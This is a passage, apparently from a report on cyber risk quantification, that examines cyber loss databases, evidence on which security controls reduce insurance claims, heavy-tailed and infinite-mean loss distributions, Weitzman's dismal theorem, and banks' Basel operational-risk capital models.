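IRIS appears to contradict this. In its fitted trend, the median loss rises fifteenfold, from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024. But the plain median of the 2024 losses was $950,000, which would make the rise only fivefold, so the size of the rise depends heavily on how the trend is fitted. The mix of incidents also changed. Median ransomware losses rose about twentyfold over the period, while the median for accidental disclosure and insider misuse fell by 95%.

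Verizon's median claim, a steadier measure, rose by 80% between 2019 and 2024. US consumer prices rose by 23% over the same period, so the real increase was a little under 50%. Some of the 2024 claims are still open and may grow. For a loss model, it is more practical to use recent losses from one type of incident than to extrapolate an overall trend.

### Cyber losses beside other business losses

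Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed and classified the empirical studies of cyber harm and concluded that neither typical nor extreme losses were exceptional. Security vendors, by contrast, often present cyber losses as a category of their own. Woods and Böhme also found that researchers disagreed about whether data breaches were becoming more frequent, and that stock markets had come to react less severely to cyber incidents.

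Cyber losses were also smaller than other losses in the SAS data, where the comparison is fair because the $100,000 cut-off applies to every loss. Malicious cyber events had a median loss of $1.23 million and a mean of $27 million, compared with $1.58 million and $41 million for other malicious events, such as ordinary fraud and theft. Losses from negligence had a mean of $57 million when they involved computers and $117 million when they did not.

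Romanosky compares the 0.4% of revenue that a typical cyber incident costs with an estimate that businesses lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year. The gap between these figures has no clear meaning, because the first is for one ordinary incident and the second is an average annual total.

Cyber losses can be very large without being exceptional, because other operational losses also include a few enormous ones. These comparisons treat each firm's loss separately, although a single software failure can hit thousands of firms at once.

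### Why well-defended firms can have more incidents

Woods and Böhme warn that studying harm alone "breeds fatalism". A manager also needs to know how much a defence would reduce the loss, and simple statistics can be wrong even about whether it reduces or increases the loss.

One causal model explains cyber outcomes through security, threat and exposure, none of which can be observed directly. Security is how well a firm protects itself, threat is how hard attackers try, and exposure is how much the firm has for them to attack. Researchers have to infer each factor from visible signs. For example, a well-run security team tends to install updates quickly and close unused network connections. Any one sign is a poor measure because a firm can install updates quickly and be careless about everything else. Studies that combine several signs therefore explain more of the difference between firms.

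A study of cyber losses can mislead if it doesn't account for how heavily attackers target each firm. Heavily targeted firms buy more security, yet they still suffer more incidents than firms that attackers ignore. Such a study could therefore make security look ineffective, even if strong security halved every firm's probability of an incident.

| | Strong security | Weak security |
|---|---|---|
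| High threat | 80 of 400 firms (20%) | 40 of 100 firms (40%) |
| Low threat | 2 of 100 firms (2%) | 16 of 400 firms (4%) |
| All firms | 82 of 500 firms (16.4%) | 56 of 500 firms (11.2%) |

A regression of incidents on security alone would show that strong security raises the probability of an incident by 5.2 percentage points. With threat added to the regression, strong security instead lowers the probability by 11 points on average. If an incident costs $1 million on average, strong security reduces a high-threat firm's expected losses by $200,000 a year, but the regression on security alone implies that it increases them by $52,000. Woods and Böhme show that real studies have this problem, with security spending and even software updates associated with more compromises.

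The Israeli survey in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, asked firms which of 20 precautions they had taken. In an ordinary regression, each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher probability of an incident, even after allowing for firm size, industry and use of cloud services. One reason is that many firms buy security after an attack, and the survey did not record when they bought it.

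To get round this, Gandal and colleagues used a government security directive from June 2017, more than a year before the period the survey covered. They reasoned that firms that had fully followed the directive probably had their precautions in place before that period. Using only the differences in precautions linked to the directive, they found that each extra precaution lowered the probability of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. For the most exposed firms, adopting six basic measures, including software updates, two-factor authentication and encryption, lowered that probability from 80% to 42%.

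The evidence that the precautions reduce incidents is stronger than the evidence for the size of the reduction. The standard error implies a 95% range for the six measures from an 81-point reduction to a 5-point increase. The method also assumes that following the directive affected incidents only through the precautions. Firms that work through a document of more than 140 pages may be careful in ways the survey missed, and the regression would attribute the effect of that care to the precautions. Gandal and colleagues expect the estimate to understate the reduction instead, because some firms probably followed the directive only after an attack. They measured whether a firm had to deal with an attack, not whether it lost money.

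### Which defences go with fewer claims

In 2021, Woods and Böhme concluded that the published evidence could not establish which defences reduce harm. Woods and Seymour returned to the question in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), using 18 studies. Eleven came from industry, where insurers can link a firm's defences to its claims. Woods and Seymour both have ties to Coalition, an insurer whose own study is among the 18.

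| Source of claims data | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh, from questionnaires | Hardening systems (removing or locking down what attackers could use) | 5.58 times less likely to claim |
| Marsh | Controls on administrators' accounts | reduction factor of 2.92 |
| Marsh | Monitoring of computers and servers | reduction factor of 2.23 |
| Marsh | Staff training | reduction factor of 1.76 |
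| Marsh | Multi-factor authentication | reduction factor of 1.44 |
| Coalition | Running software its maker no longer supports | 3.69 times as likely to claim |
| Coalition | One unresolved critical vulnerability | 33% more likely to claim |
| At-Bay | Microsoft email on the firm's own servers, compared with Google's cloud email | 0.19% of firms claimed, compared with 0.07% |

Reducing what attackers can reach ranked first across the studies, and installing updates quickly ranked second. This ranking makes technical sense, which is a reason to trust it.

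The ratios are harder to use because none of the studies was a randomised trial, and Marsh tested each control separately without allowing for the others. The effects of safeguards overlap, as the National Bureau of Standards warned in 1979, so multiplying the five Marsh factors in the table would overstate their combined effect. The product implies a cut in claims of about 92-fold for a firm that adopts all five controls.

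The measured benefit of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, differs greatly between studies of accounts and studies of firms. A Microsoft study found that it reduced the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99%, yet in Marsh's data on whole firms it had the smallest effect of the 11 controls. This may be because firms apply it unevenly and an attacker needs only one unprotected way in. Woods and Seymour also found a sign that a firm's general competence distorts the results. Ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom 69% of the time, against 81% for those without it, although a login check does nothing to restore encrypted files. Well-run firms probably have both better login security and better ways to recover. This bias makes controls look more effective than they are. High threat has the opposite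 effect, and an analyst seldom knows which bias is larger.

Savings can also be small even when the ratio is large. If the email system caused the whole difference At-Bay found and the average claim cost $1 million, switching to Google would save a firm about $1,200 on average over the period measured.

### Inputs that the records support

Analysts can use these records to make usable estimates of how often common incidents happen and what they typically cost, once they specify the type of incident, the size of firm and what counts as an incident. A small US business can estimate its typical insured loss at tens of thousands of dollars. A few percent a year is a reasonable starting point for the chance of a harmful incident, though the true figure for a particular firm could easily be several times higher or lower.

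The average loss is much less certain. A lognormal distribution fitted to Verizon's claims, using the median of $83,000 and the $920,000 that one claim in ten exceeds, has a sigma of about 1.9 and a mean of about $480,000. Using the threshold for the worst 2.5% of claims instead of the worst 10% gives a sigma of 2.1 and a mean of about $740,000. Verizon deliberately does not publish the true mean but says it has seven figures, so it is at least $1 million. A curve that fits the ordinary claims well therefore underestimates the mean by at least a quarter, and possibly by much more.

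The problem is worse for large companies. The IRIS figures imply a sigma of about 2 for firms with revenue under $100 million and about 2.9 for those above $10 billion. The lognormal mean is therefore about seven times the median for the smaller firms and about 67 times the median for the larger ones. The few largest losses on record mostly determine that estimate.

The other weak input is how much a defence reduces losses. The evidence is good enough to put updates and hardening near the top of a list of defences, but not to determine whether a particular control will reduce a particular firm's losses by 40% or 10%. For an AI developer estimating the cost of having its model weights stolen, the records offer some guide to how often intruders get into large companies, but almost none to how much the theft would cost.

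## When rare losses dominate the average

A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean, even when a few enormous losses mostly determine it. Some other distributions have tails so heavy that the mean is infinite, which leaves no ALE to estimate. Several statisticians think cyber losses follow such a distribution. Others disagree, and the loss records are too short to settle the question.

### The Pareto tail

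The usual model of a very heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, which the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto used to describe incomes. The probability that a loss X is greater than an amount x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest loss the curve covers and α is the tail index. A loss ten times as large is always less likely by the same factor, 10^α. This factor is about 32 if α is 1.5, but only 5 if α is 0.7. In a lognormal distribution, by contrast, each tenfold step cuts the probability by more than the step before.

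The mean loss equals the area under the exceedance curve. Between zero and m the height of the curve is 1, because every loss is at least m, so this part of the area is m. Integrating the formula from m upwards gives the rest, which is m/(α − 1). Adding the two gives

mean = m + m/(α − 1) = α × m/(α − 1)

This holds only if α is greater than 1. At 1 or below, the curve falls so slowly that the area under it is infinite.

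The worst fraction p of events carries a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the expected loss. The table uses an m of $1 million.

| Tail index α | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 22% |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | 66% |
| 1.01 | $2.0 million | $101 million | 96% |
| 0.7 | $2.7 million | infinite | undefined |

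The typical loss is nearly the same in the first three rows, but the mean rises more than thirtyfold. Analysts therefore need a precise value of α, which they rarely have. To compute the commonly used Hill estimate, they divide each of the largest recorded losses by the smallest of them, average the logarithms of these ratios and take the reciprocal. If 50 large losses give an estimate of 1.1, the 95% range runs from about 0.8 to 1.4, so the mean could be anywhere from $3.5 million to infinite.

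### Why a cap does not rescue the estimate

In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) defend the use of these models even though no real loss can have an infinite mean, because the world contains a finite amount of money. They argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that putting a bound on them can give varying or even misleading results.

A short calculation bears them out. Suppose that no loss can exceed a cap C, and that any loss the curve puts above C counts as exactly C. The mean is then

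capped mean = m + m × [(C/m)^(1 − α) − 1] / (1 − α)

| Cap | Mean at α = 1.5 | Mean at α = 1.1 | Mean at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2.9 million | $6.0 million | $24 million |
| $10 billion | $3.0 million | $7.0 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $3.0 million | $7.8 million | $103 million |
| $1 trillion | $3.0 million | $8.5 million | $208 million |

The cap on losses makes almost no difference to the mean when the tail exponent is 1.5, but when it is 0.7, every tenfold increase in the cap roughly doubles the mean. An analyst could defend a cap of $10 billion, because few companies have ever lost so much, or $100 billion, because some companies are worth far more than that. With an exponent of 0.7, a company that expects one loss every five years would have an ALE of $10 million under the lower cap and $21 million under the higher one, and past losses would not help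 the analyst choose between them.

The means at 0.7 also depend on how the cap is applied. If losses above the cap are impossible, rather than counted as equal to it, the means fall to $35 million for a $10 billion cap and $71 million for a $100 billion cap, so raising the cap tenfold still roughly doubles the mean.

### Sample averages and pooling

When losses have heavy tails, the sample average approaches the true mean very slowly as data accumulates, and it is usually too low. For a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.1 and a true mean of $11 million, a typical sample of 100 losses averages about $5 million, and a typical sample of 1,000 about $6 million. Even a million losses typically average only a little over $8 million. Most samples lack the gigantic losses that make up much of the true mean, while the few samples that contain one overshoot it. Halving the error takes about 2,000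 times as much data, compared with four times for losses with moderate tails.

If the tail index α is below 1, the average does not converge as more losses are collected. At α = 0.7, collecting ten times as many losses raises the typical average about 2.7-fold. Chen and Wang point out that Monte Carlo simulation fails for the same reason, because it also relies on convergence. The software will still print a mean, but that mean will depend on how many years it simulated.

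Diversification can also increase the chance of a large loss. Suppose ten firms face independent losses and agree to share them, each paying a tenth of the total. Each firm then pays more than $1 billion if any firm in the group loses more than $10 billion. At an α of 0.7, a $10 billion loss is a fifth as likely as a $1 billion loss, but any of the ten firms could suffer it. Sharing therefore doubles each firm's chance of paying more than $1 billion. At an α of 1.5, it cuts that chance by about two-thirds.

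Chen and Wang report that spreading exposure across independent Pareto risks with an infinite mean raises the probability of exceeding any given loss, not only the very largest. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) notes that this also holds for some risks that tend to offset one another. Chen and Wang also describe a market model in which firms facing such risks may swap them but never share them.

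These results assume that each firm pays its full share of the losses, however large. Real firms go bankrupt and insurance policies have limits, so the penalty for pooling is smaller in practice. Still, an insurer needs some idea of α before assuming that a larger pool is safer.

### The dispute over breach sizes

Much of the statistical work on extreme cyber losses measures them in stolen records instead of money. One reason is that the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse register, which counts records, is free, while the SAS database of dollar losses requires a subscription, as He and colleagues note.

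In an early and influential study, *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) examined 956 breaches between 2000 and 2008 and fitted a Pareto tail to those that exposed more than about 70,000 people's data. They estimated α at 0.7 ± 0.1, with similar values for companies, schools, governments and hospitals. With a tail this heavy, twice as many breaches would typically expose about 2.7 times as many records, because the largest breach is likely to be bigger when there are more breaches.

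Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each. Breaches this large made up fewer than 10% of all events but over 99% of the records. The tail grew heavier between 2007 and 2015, as its exponent α fell from 0.57 to 0.37. They found signs of a maximum breach size, then about 200 million records, and expected it to grow by half within five years. A maximum makes the mean finite, but estimates of the mean then depend on where that maximum is set.

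In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) disagreed on both the shape of the distribution and the trend. They tested more than 20 distributions on 2,253 US breaches of every size from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, and only the lognormal was consistent with the data. Neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had grown in a decade, even among those of 500,000 records or more. They argued that people who reported sudden growth had mistaken the noise of a heavy tail for a trend. In simulations with no trend, the total number of exposed records rose by 282% or more in about one year in six.

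The two sides disagree less about the distribution's shape than they seem to. For deliberate attacks, the fitted lognormal has a median of about 3,100 records and a sigma of about 3.3, so its mean is more than 200 times its median. Over a limited range, a lognormal this wide looks like a Pareto distribution. Its slope corresponds to an α of 0.45 at 70,000 records, 0.66 at one million and 0.85 at ten million, and reaches 1 only at about 60 million. Edwards and colleagues accept that the power law in the earlier work is indistinguishable from the tail of their own curve. They also found that their curve fits less well above a million records, the range that matters most for the mean.

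In December 2016, Yahoo disclosed a breach of one billion accounts, and in October 2017 it raised the number to three billion, ten times the maximum that Wheatley and colleagues had projected for 2020. They had warned that this maximum might be exceeded, since Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion people. Raising the maximum in their simplest model to three billion, without changing α, increases the expected size of a large breach from 3.1 million records to about 15 million.

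The lognormal did little better. The central estimates of Edwards and colleagues imply a chance of about 0.3% that a breach of three billion records would come to light in the three years from September 2015. With the rate of 76 large breaches a year that Wheatley and colleagues measured, a Pareto tail with an α of 0.7 and no maximum implies a chance of about 10%. This single event is evidence against the two models with thinner tails, but it can't prove that the Pareto distribution is right.

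### From records to dollars

A heavy tail in the number of records breached doesn't necessarily mean a heavy tail in costs, because some costs, such as investigators' and lawyers' bills, don't rise in proportion to the number of records. Edwards and colleagues compared two cost models. One uses a flat cost of $201 per record, so a breach of 80 million records costs $16 billion. In the other, cost rises with the number of records to the power 0.76, and the same breach costs about $2.1 billion. For all US breaches over three years, the flat rate gave a total of up to $179 billion, and the other model gave at most $20 billion.

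The choice also changes the tail index, α. If costs rise with the number of records to the power 0.76, an α of 0.7 in records becomes about 0.92 in dollars, and an α of 0.8 becomes about 1.05. The average is finite only when α is above 1, so the average dollar loss could be finite or infinite within the margin of error of Maillart and Sornette's estimate.

Even this conversion may be too simple. Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, found no clear relationship between the number of records affected and the money lost. They analysed the 4,667 events in the Advisen database from 2008 to 2020 with a known dollar loss, only 3.5% of all the events. The median loss was $108,000. The mean was $16.8 million, higher than 90% of the losses. The largest 0.5%, about 23 events, cost roughly as much as all the others combined.

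In the same data, about 1.4% of losses were above $100 million and 0.17% were above $1 billion. This eightfold drop for a tenfold increase in size gives a rough estimate for α of about 0.9. But only about eight losses were above $1 billion, so the true value could easily be 0.6 or 1.2.

Largely the same team had reached a bleaker conclusion from 3,792 of these losses in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021). Most of their Hill estimates, by incident type and industry, were below 0.5, and they concluded that cyber losses by and large have an infinite mean. This is probably too pessimistic about the far tail. If α were 0.5, the database should contain about 21 losses above $1 billion, but it contains eight. The estimates cover a range of thresholds, and the lower ones include ordinary losses, which are a poor guide to extreme ones.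 Chen and Wang suggest using only the largest 1% to 5% of losses.

*Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2022) compares several estimators, including some that discard the largest losses because reported amounts of that size may never be paid in full. Insurance premiums ranged from affordable to prohibitive depending on the method. The method matters this much because a single loss can dominate the average. Among 668 losses in the information industry, the average was $12 million and the largest was $5 billion. Without that loss, which was presumably the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 privacy penalty against Facebook, the average would be $4.6 million.

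Some data suggest that the expected loss is finite, which Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) regard as a condition for insuring the risk. Their paper, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, bases this finding on complaints to the French Gendarmerie, a national police force, from a database of more than 200,000 records. But the Gendarmerie mainly serves small towns and rural areas, and many of the complaints come from individuals and small businesses. The finding is therefore encouraging for an insurer of small firms, but it is weak evidence about losses at a multinational or an AI developer.

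More recent estimates do not put the tail index, α, clearly above 1. The Cyentia Institute's 2025 figures for the largest companies imply a lognormal distribution so wide that, near the 95th percentile of losses per incident, it has the same slope as a Pareto tail with an α of about 0.7.

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied events that affected several insured organisations at once. They used Google's Gemini model to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, and measured each event by its number of victims. They fitted a power law to these counts and got a tail index of 0.74. A lognormal fitted slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they kept the power law because they wanted a worst case.

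Henderson and colleagues extrapolated from the largest event, the 2023 attacks through the file-transfer software MOVEit, to which they assigned a loss of $2 billion. They estimated that a $200 billion event would occur about once in 206 years. When they resampled the data, the standard deviation of that figure was 621 years, so it is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. They find it reassuring because natural disasters of that size have happened more often. The average annual loss is less reassuring because it depends on the largest loss assumed possible. With their tail index and a $2 billion event every four years, the expected annual loss is about $5 billion if no event can exceed $200 billion, and about $10 billion if the limit is $2 trillion.

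All these estimates assume that past losses come from the same process as future ones. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Most attackers want money and have little reason to destroy the shared systems they profit from, so the record consists mostly of their attacks. A rare attacker who wants disruption would target those systems. The paper's model assumes that such an attack costs more than anything else, so if it has a 1% chance of happening, it accounts for all of the worst 1% of outcomes, however costly ordinary crime is. Estimates based on past losses would therefore be biased, and more years of data on profit-seeking criminals would not correct them.

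### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists have argued over whether cost-benefit analysis can handle catastrophes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) asked how much consumption society should give up today to have one more unit for certain in the future. An extra unit is worth most to people who have very little, so the answer depends on how likely people in the future are to be desperately poor.

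Weitzman assumed, as economists often do, that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He also assumed that people must estimate the spread of future outcomes from limited data. Even if growth follows a bell curve, uncertainty about the curve's width gives the forecast much heavier tails.

To see how these assumptions combine, suppose each further tenfold fall in consumption is a tenth as likely as the one before, but makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. Each step then adds ten times as much to the dollar's expected value as the previous step, so the total is infinite. Society should apparently sacrifice almost everything it has for a little more security. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

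Capping losses at the world's total wealth does not remove the infinity, because it comes from the value of the last few dollars rather than the number of dollars lost. Weitzman obtained a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, which depended on the value placed on the survival of civilisation. Nobody knows how to measure that value, and the result was very sensitive to it. That value has the same role as the cap on a Pareto loss.

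William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted the mathematics but thought the conditions were too special to rule out ordinary economic analysis. The theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and people are sufficiently averse to extreme poverty; otherwise, the expected value is finite. Nordhaus also objected to the preferences it implies, because people with those preferences would pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of ruin, and real societies do not. Societies can also learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens.

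Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, its expected value is finite even when losses are heavy-tailed. A thin-tailed forecast can then justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. How much to spend depends on the whole distribution and on how bad the worst outcomes are, not on the tail index alone.

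These are good objections to an infinite budget, but they don't establish which limit to use, and Weitzman's more modest claim was that the choice of limit can dominate the answer. A company setting a security budget can avoid most of this debate because it cannot lose more than it is worth, but that is harder for a government weighing a threat to millions of people.

### Estimates that survive a heavy tail

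Percentiles are finite even when the mean is not. In a Pareto distribution with m = $1 million and α = 0.7, one loss in ten exceeds $27 million, whether the cap is $10 billion or $1 trillion. An analyst with 1,000 past losses would have about 100 above that amount, enough to estimate it to within about 14%. One loss in a hundred exceeds $720 million, and an estimate of that threshold has a typical error of about 45%. One in a thousand exceeds $19 billion, but the analyst would have only about one loss that large, so any estimate of that threshold is mostly extrapolation.

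Value at risk works in the same way, and is reliable only as far out as the data go. Tail value at risk, the average loss above the value at risk, is infinite whenever the mean is. Banks had this problem when they fitted infinite-mean curves to their operational losses. A bounded distribution, which some models of AI risk use, can hide the problem, but the chosen bound then affects the result.

Analysts can sometimes compare two options without using an average. A control that halves incident frequency lowers the whole exceedance curve, so it helps whatever α is. Chen and Wang note that such a ranking remains valid when the mean is infinite, although it does not show how much the control is worth in money.

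For losses larger than any in the data, using a stress scenario is more honest than relying on a fitted curve. The company describes a specific event, such as losing all its data centres for two weeks, estimates the cost and checks whether it would survive. It can do this without a precise probability. Shevchenko and colleagues also recommend scenarios, because past losses are a poor guide to a changing threat. But someone has to think of the event, and a company that cannot afford to prepare for every scenario still has to judge which ones are likely enough to matter.

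A contract that limits payments can make the average loss it covers more reliable. If an insurance policy pays at most $10 million per incident, with no deductible and an m of $1 million, the expected payment is $3.1 million when α is 1.1 and $4.3 million when it is 0.7. The insurer can price this policy reasonably well without knowing which α is right. With a limit of $100 million, the expected payments are $4.7 million and $10.9 million, so a mistake about α costs far more.

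An insurance policy limit, unlike a cap assumed by a modeller, does bound the insurer's loss. The customer bears any loss above the limit, and once the customer is bankrupt, the people it harmed bear the rest. An AI developer's own expected loss can therefore be finite and fairly easy to estimate even when the expected harm to everyone else is neither.

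## How banks used loss distributions to set capital

The biggest practical trial of these methods has been at large banks. For more than a decade, regulators let these banks simulate a year of losses and hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in a thousand. Capital is a bank's own funds, mostly shareholders' money, which absorb losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards that national bank regulators adopt, allowed these internal models in its 2004 framework, Basel II, and withdrew them in a revision agreed in 2017.

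The models covered operational risk, which the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes fines and legal settlements but excludes bad strategy and damage to reputation. It also covers hacking, computer outages, fraud, clerical errors and rogue traders. One trader bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995 by losing about £827 million, and Société Générale lost €4.9 billion to unauthorised trades in 2008.

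### The 1-in-1,000-year standard

Basel II gave banks three ways to calculate capital for operational risk. The simplest set it at 15% of average gross income, and a second used 12% to 18% depending on the line of business. Under both methods, two banks with the same income from the same lines of business needed the same capital, even if one managed its risks better.

The third was the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), under which a bank used its own model if its supervisor approved. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* let the bank choose its statistical method but required capital to cover the 99.9th percentile of annual losses. This value at risk is the loss that a bank should exceed in one year out of 1,000. The bank needed at least five years of its own loss records, or three when it first adopted the method. For internal planning, banks typically used about the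 99.97th percentile, or one year in 3,300, according to *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014).

Most banks met the standard with the loss distribution approach, which is another name for the frequency-severity simulation. The Basel Committee's categories divide a bank into eight business lines, such as retail banking and asset management, and its losses into seven event types, making a grid of 56 cells. In principle, a bank ran a separate simulation for each cell and combined the totals. In practice, banks merged many cells because some contained few losses.

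US regulators' 2004 survey of bank losses illustrates how much the event types differ. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) reproduces the results, which cover about 18,400 losses a year, each of $10,000 or more.

| Event type | Share of losses by number | Share by amount |
|---|---|---|
| External fraud | 39.0% | 5.1% |
| Errors in processing and delivery | 35.3% | 9.6% |
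| Clients, products and business practices | 9.2% | 79.8% |
| Business disruption and system failures | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Most of the money was lost in the category that includes mis-selling, market manipulation and breaches of duty to clients, where a few enormous legal cases dominated the total. The category closest to a technology outage had only about 130 losses a year across all the banks.

### Combining four kinds of evidence

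A bank's own records contain few or no extreme losses, so the AMA rules required three further inputs. One was data on other banks' losses. The largest pool of this data belongs to ORX, an industry consortium whose members report every operational loss above €20,000. By 2015 it had 65 members and records of about 350,000 losses. The other two were scenarios, in which managers estimated the likelihood and cost of events that had not yet happened, and assessments of the bank's business environment and controls.

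Banks combined these inputs in many ways, some of them improvised. Shevchenko and Peters review the more formal Bayesian methods, which start from an outside estimate and adjust it as the bank's own experience accumulates. Suppose pooled data suggest that a bank of this kind has 0.5 large losses a year, and the analyst gives that estimate the same weight as five years of direct experience. The bank itself has had no large losses in five years. The combined estimate is 2.5 losses in ten years, or 0.25 a year. This is more sensible than either 0.5 or zero, but the weight is the analyst's judgement, and a weight of ten years would give 0.33.

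Banks relied on scenarios for much of the far tail of their loss distributions. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 10.6 million actual losses from 119 banks, totalling €59.6 billion. The 20 largest losses made up 29.5% of that total. Many banks had about twenty scenarios above €10 million for every actual loss of that size.

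The scenarios at a typical bank implied a loss of more than €88 million once in 100 years and more than €194 million once in 1,000 years. The rarer loss is only 2.2 times as large, whereas on a Pareto curve it would be ten times as large with a tail index of 1 and about three times with an index of 2. The comparison is rough because these are medians across banks and the Basel Committee had to fit curves to some of the answers. Still, the managers seem to have imagined a much thinner tail than statisticians were finding in the loss records.

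### What the tail fits found

*The Modelling of Operational Risk* (Moscadelli, 2004), an early large study, used more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee. Moscadelli compared ordinary insurance distributions with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that fits a separate curve to the losses above a high threshold and ignores the rest. The extreme value curve described the largest losses well. Embrechts notes in *Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk* that some of the fitted curves had infinite means.

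Infinite means were awkward for regulators as well as banks, because one business line with an infinite mean gives the whole bank an infinite mean. *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) also raised the problem of diversification. A bank that could not justify its correlation assumptions had to add up the 1-in-1,000-year losses of its separate cells. That sum can be too low when the mean is infinite, even though the cells are unlikely to all have their worst year together. Suppose eight business lines have independent losses with the same Pareto tail. With a tail index of 1.5, the mean is finite and the bank's true 1-in-1,000-year loss is about half the sum, so adding is cautious. With an index of 0.7, the mean is infinite and the true loss is about 2.4 times the sum, so the rule leaves the bank with far too little capital.

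Other researchers preferred different curves. Embrechts reports that Dutta and Perry concluded in 2006 that extreme value theory failed, partly because they wanted a distribution to give realistic capital estimates as well as fit the data. De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan, in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, found that banks' losses looked heavy-tailed but could not formally reject a lognormal. Requiring realistic estimates is reasonable when several curves fit equally well, but the modeler then has to know roughly how much capital a bank needs before using the model to calculate it.

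### How much data the standard required

A bank with ten losses a year in one cell would need 1,000 years of records to expect even one 1-in-1,000-year total, and far more to measure that total accurately. Shevchenko and Peters calculate that, for lognormal losses with a sigma of 2, estimating the 99.9th percentile of single losses to within 10% takes about 141,000 losses. With 1,000 losses, the margin of error is larger than the percentile itself. For the annual total at ten losses a year, the bank would need about a million losses, or 100,000 years of records.

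Every bank greatly reduced these numbers by assuming a particular curve, but the answer then depends on the curve far beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data* (2009), Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether the available records, internal or external, could meet the standard at all. In a talk on the same problems, *Challenges in measuring operational risks from loss data* (2010), Mignola called many of them "insurmountable" and suggested changing the rules. He was chairman of ORX and head of operational risk at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo when he told a conference that the 99.9% standard was fundamentally flawed, according to Central Banking's *Basel's '99.9% standard' for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief*.

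### One more loss, or somebody else's

Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, give a disguised example from a large US bank. Its modellers fitted a lognormal distribution to one category of losses by looking for the median and sigma that made the recorded losses most probable. They found that a wide range of pairs fitted almost equally well. Depending on which pair they chose, the bank needed $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion of capital.

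Suppose a bank has recorded 100 losses of one type in ten years, with a median of $100,000 and a sigma of 2. Its capital figure, the 1-in-1,000-year total from the fitted curve, is about $180 million, but uncertainty in the median and sigma gives a 95% range from about $60 million to more than $500 million. The bank then has a $100 million loss, which should happen about once in 360 years under the fitted curve. Adding this loss to the data raises sigma only from 2 to 2.1, but it raises the capital figure to about $280 million.

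Outliers provide most of the information about the tail of a bank's loss distribution. Discarding them, a common way to stabilise an estimate, makes the capital figure steadier but probably too low.

The extra loss could also come from another bank. ORX removes names and descriptions before sharing its data, leaving only the region, business line and event type. A bank that had no part in setting LIBOR, the interest-rate benchmark that several banks rigged, could find the fines for the rigging in its own model and be unable to prove they were irrelevant. In a profit warning, Commerzbank attributed a lower capital ratio partly to new losses in external databases, according to GlobalCapital's *The madness of operational risk*.

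Ames and colleagues object most to the effect on incentives. After a large loss, a bank normally repairs the control that failed, so its risk may fall just as its model raises its capital requirement. Scenarios and control assessments could have reflected the repair, but US supervisors feared that banks would use them to argue for lower capital. Banks came to believe that these inputs could only raise their requirements. Two of the three authors worked for Oliver Wyman, a consultancy with bank clients, and Scott took part under a consulting arrangement with State Street, a large US bank. These ties make their sympathy for the banks unsurprising, but the supervisors' fear was also reasonable.

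### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the models

Supervisors had known for years that banks' models differed. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) describes 42 banks that used the approach or were close to approval. Most modelled loss frequency with a Poisson distribution, but they differed widely in their severity curves, how they treated correlation and how they weighted the four inputs. How finely a bank divided its losses seemed to depend as much on the modeller's preferences as on the bank's risks.

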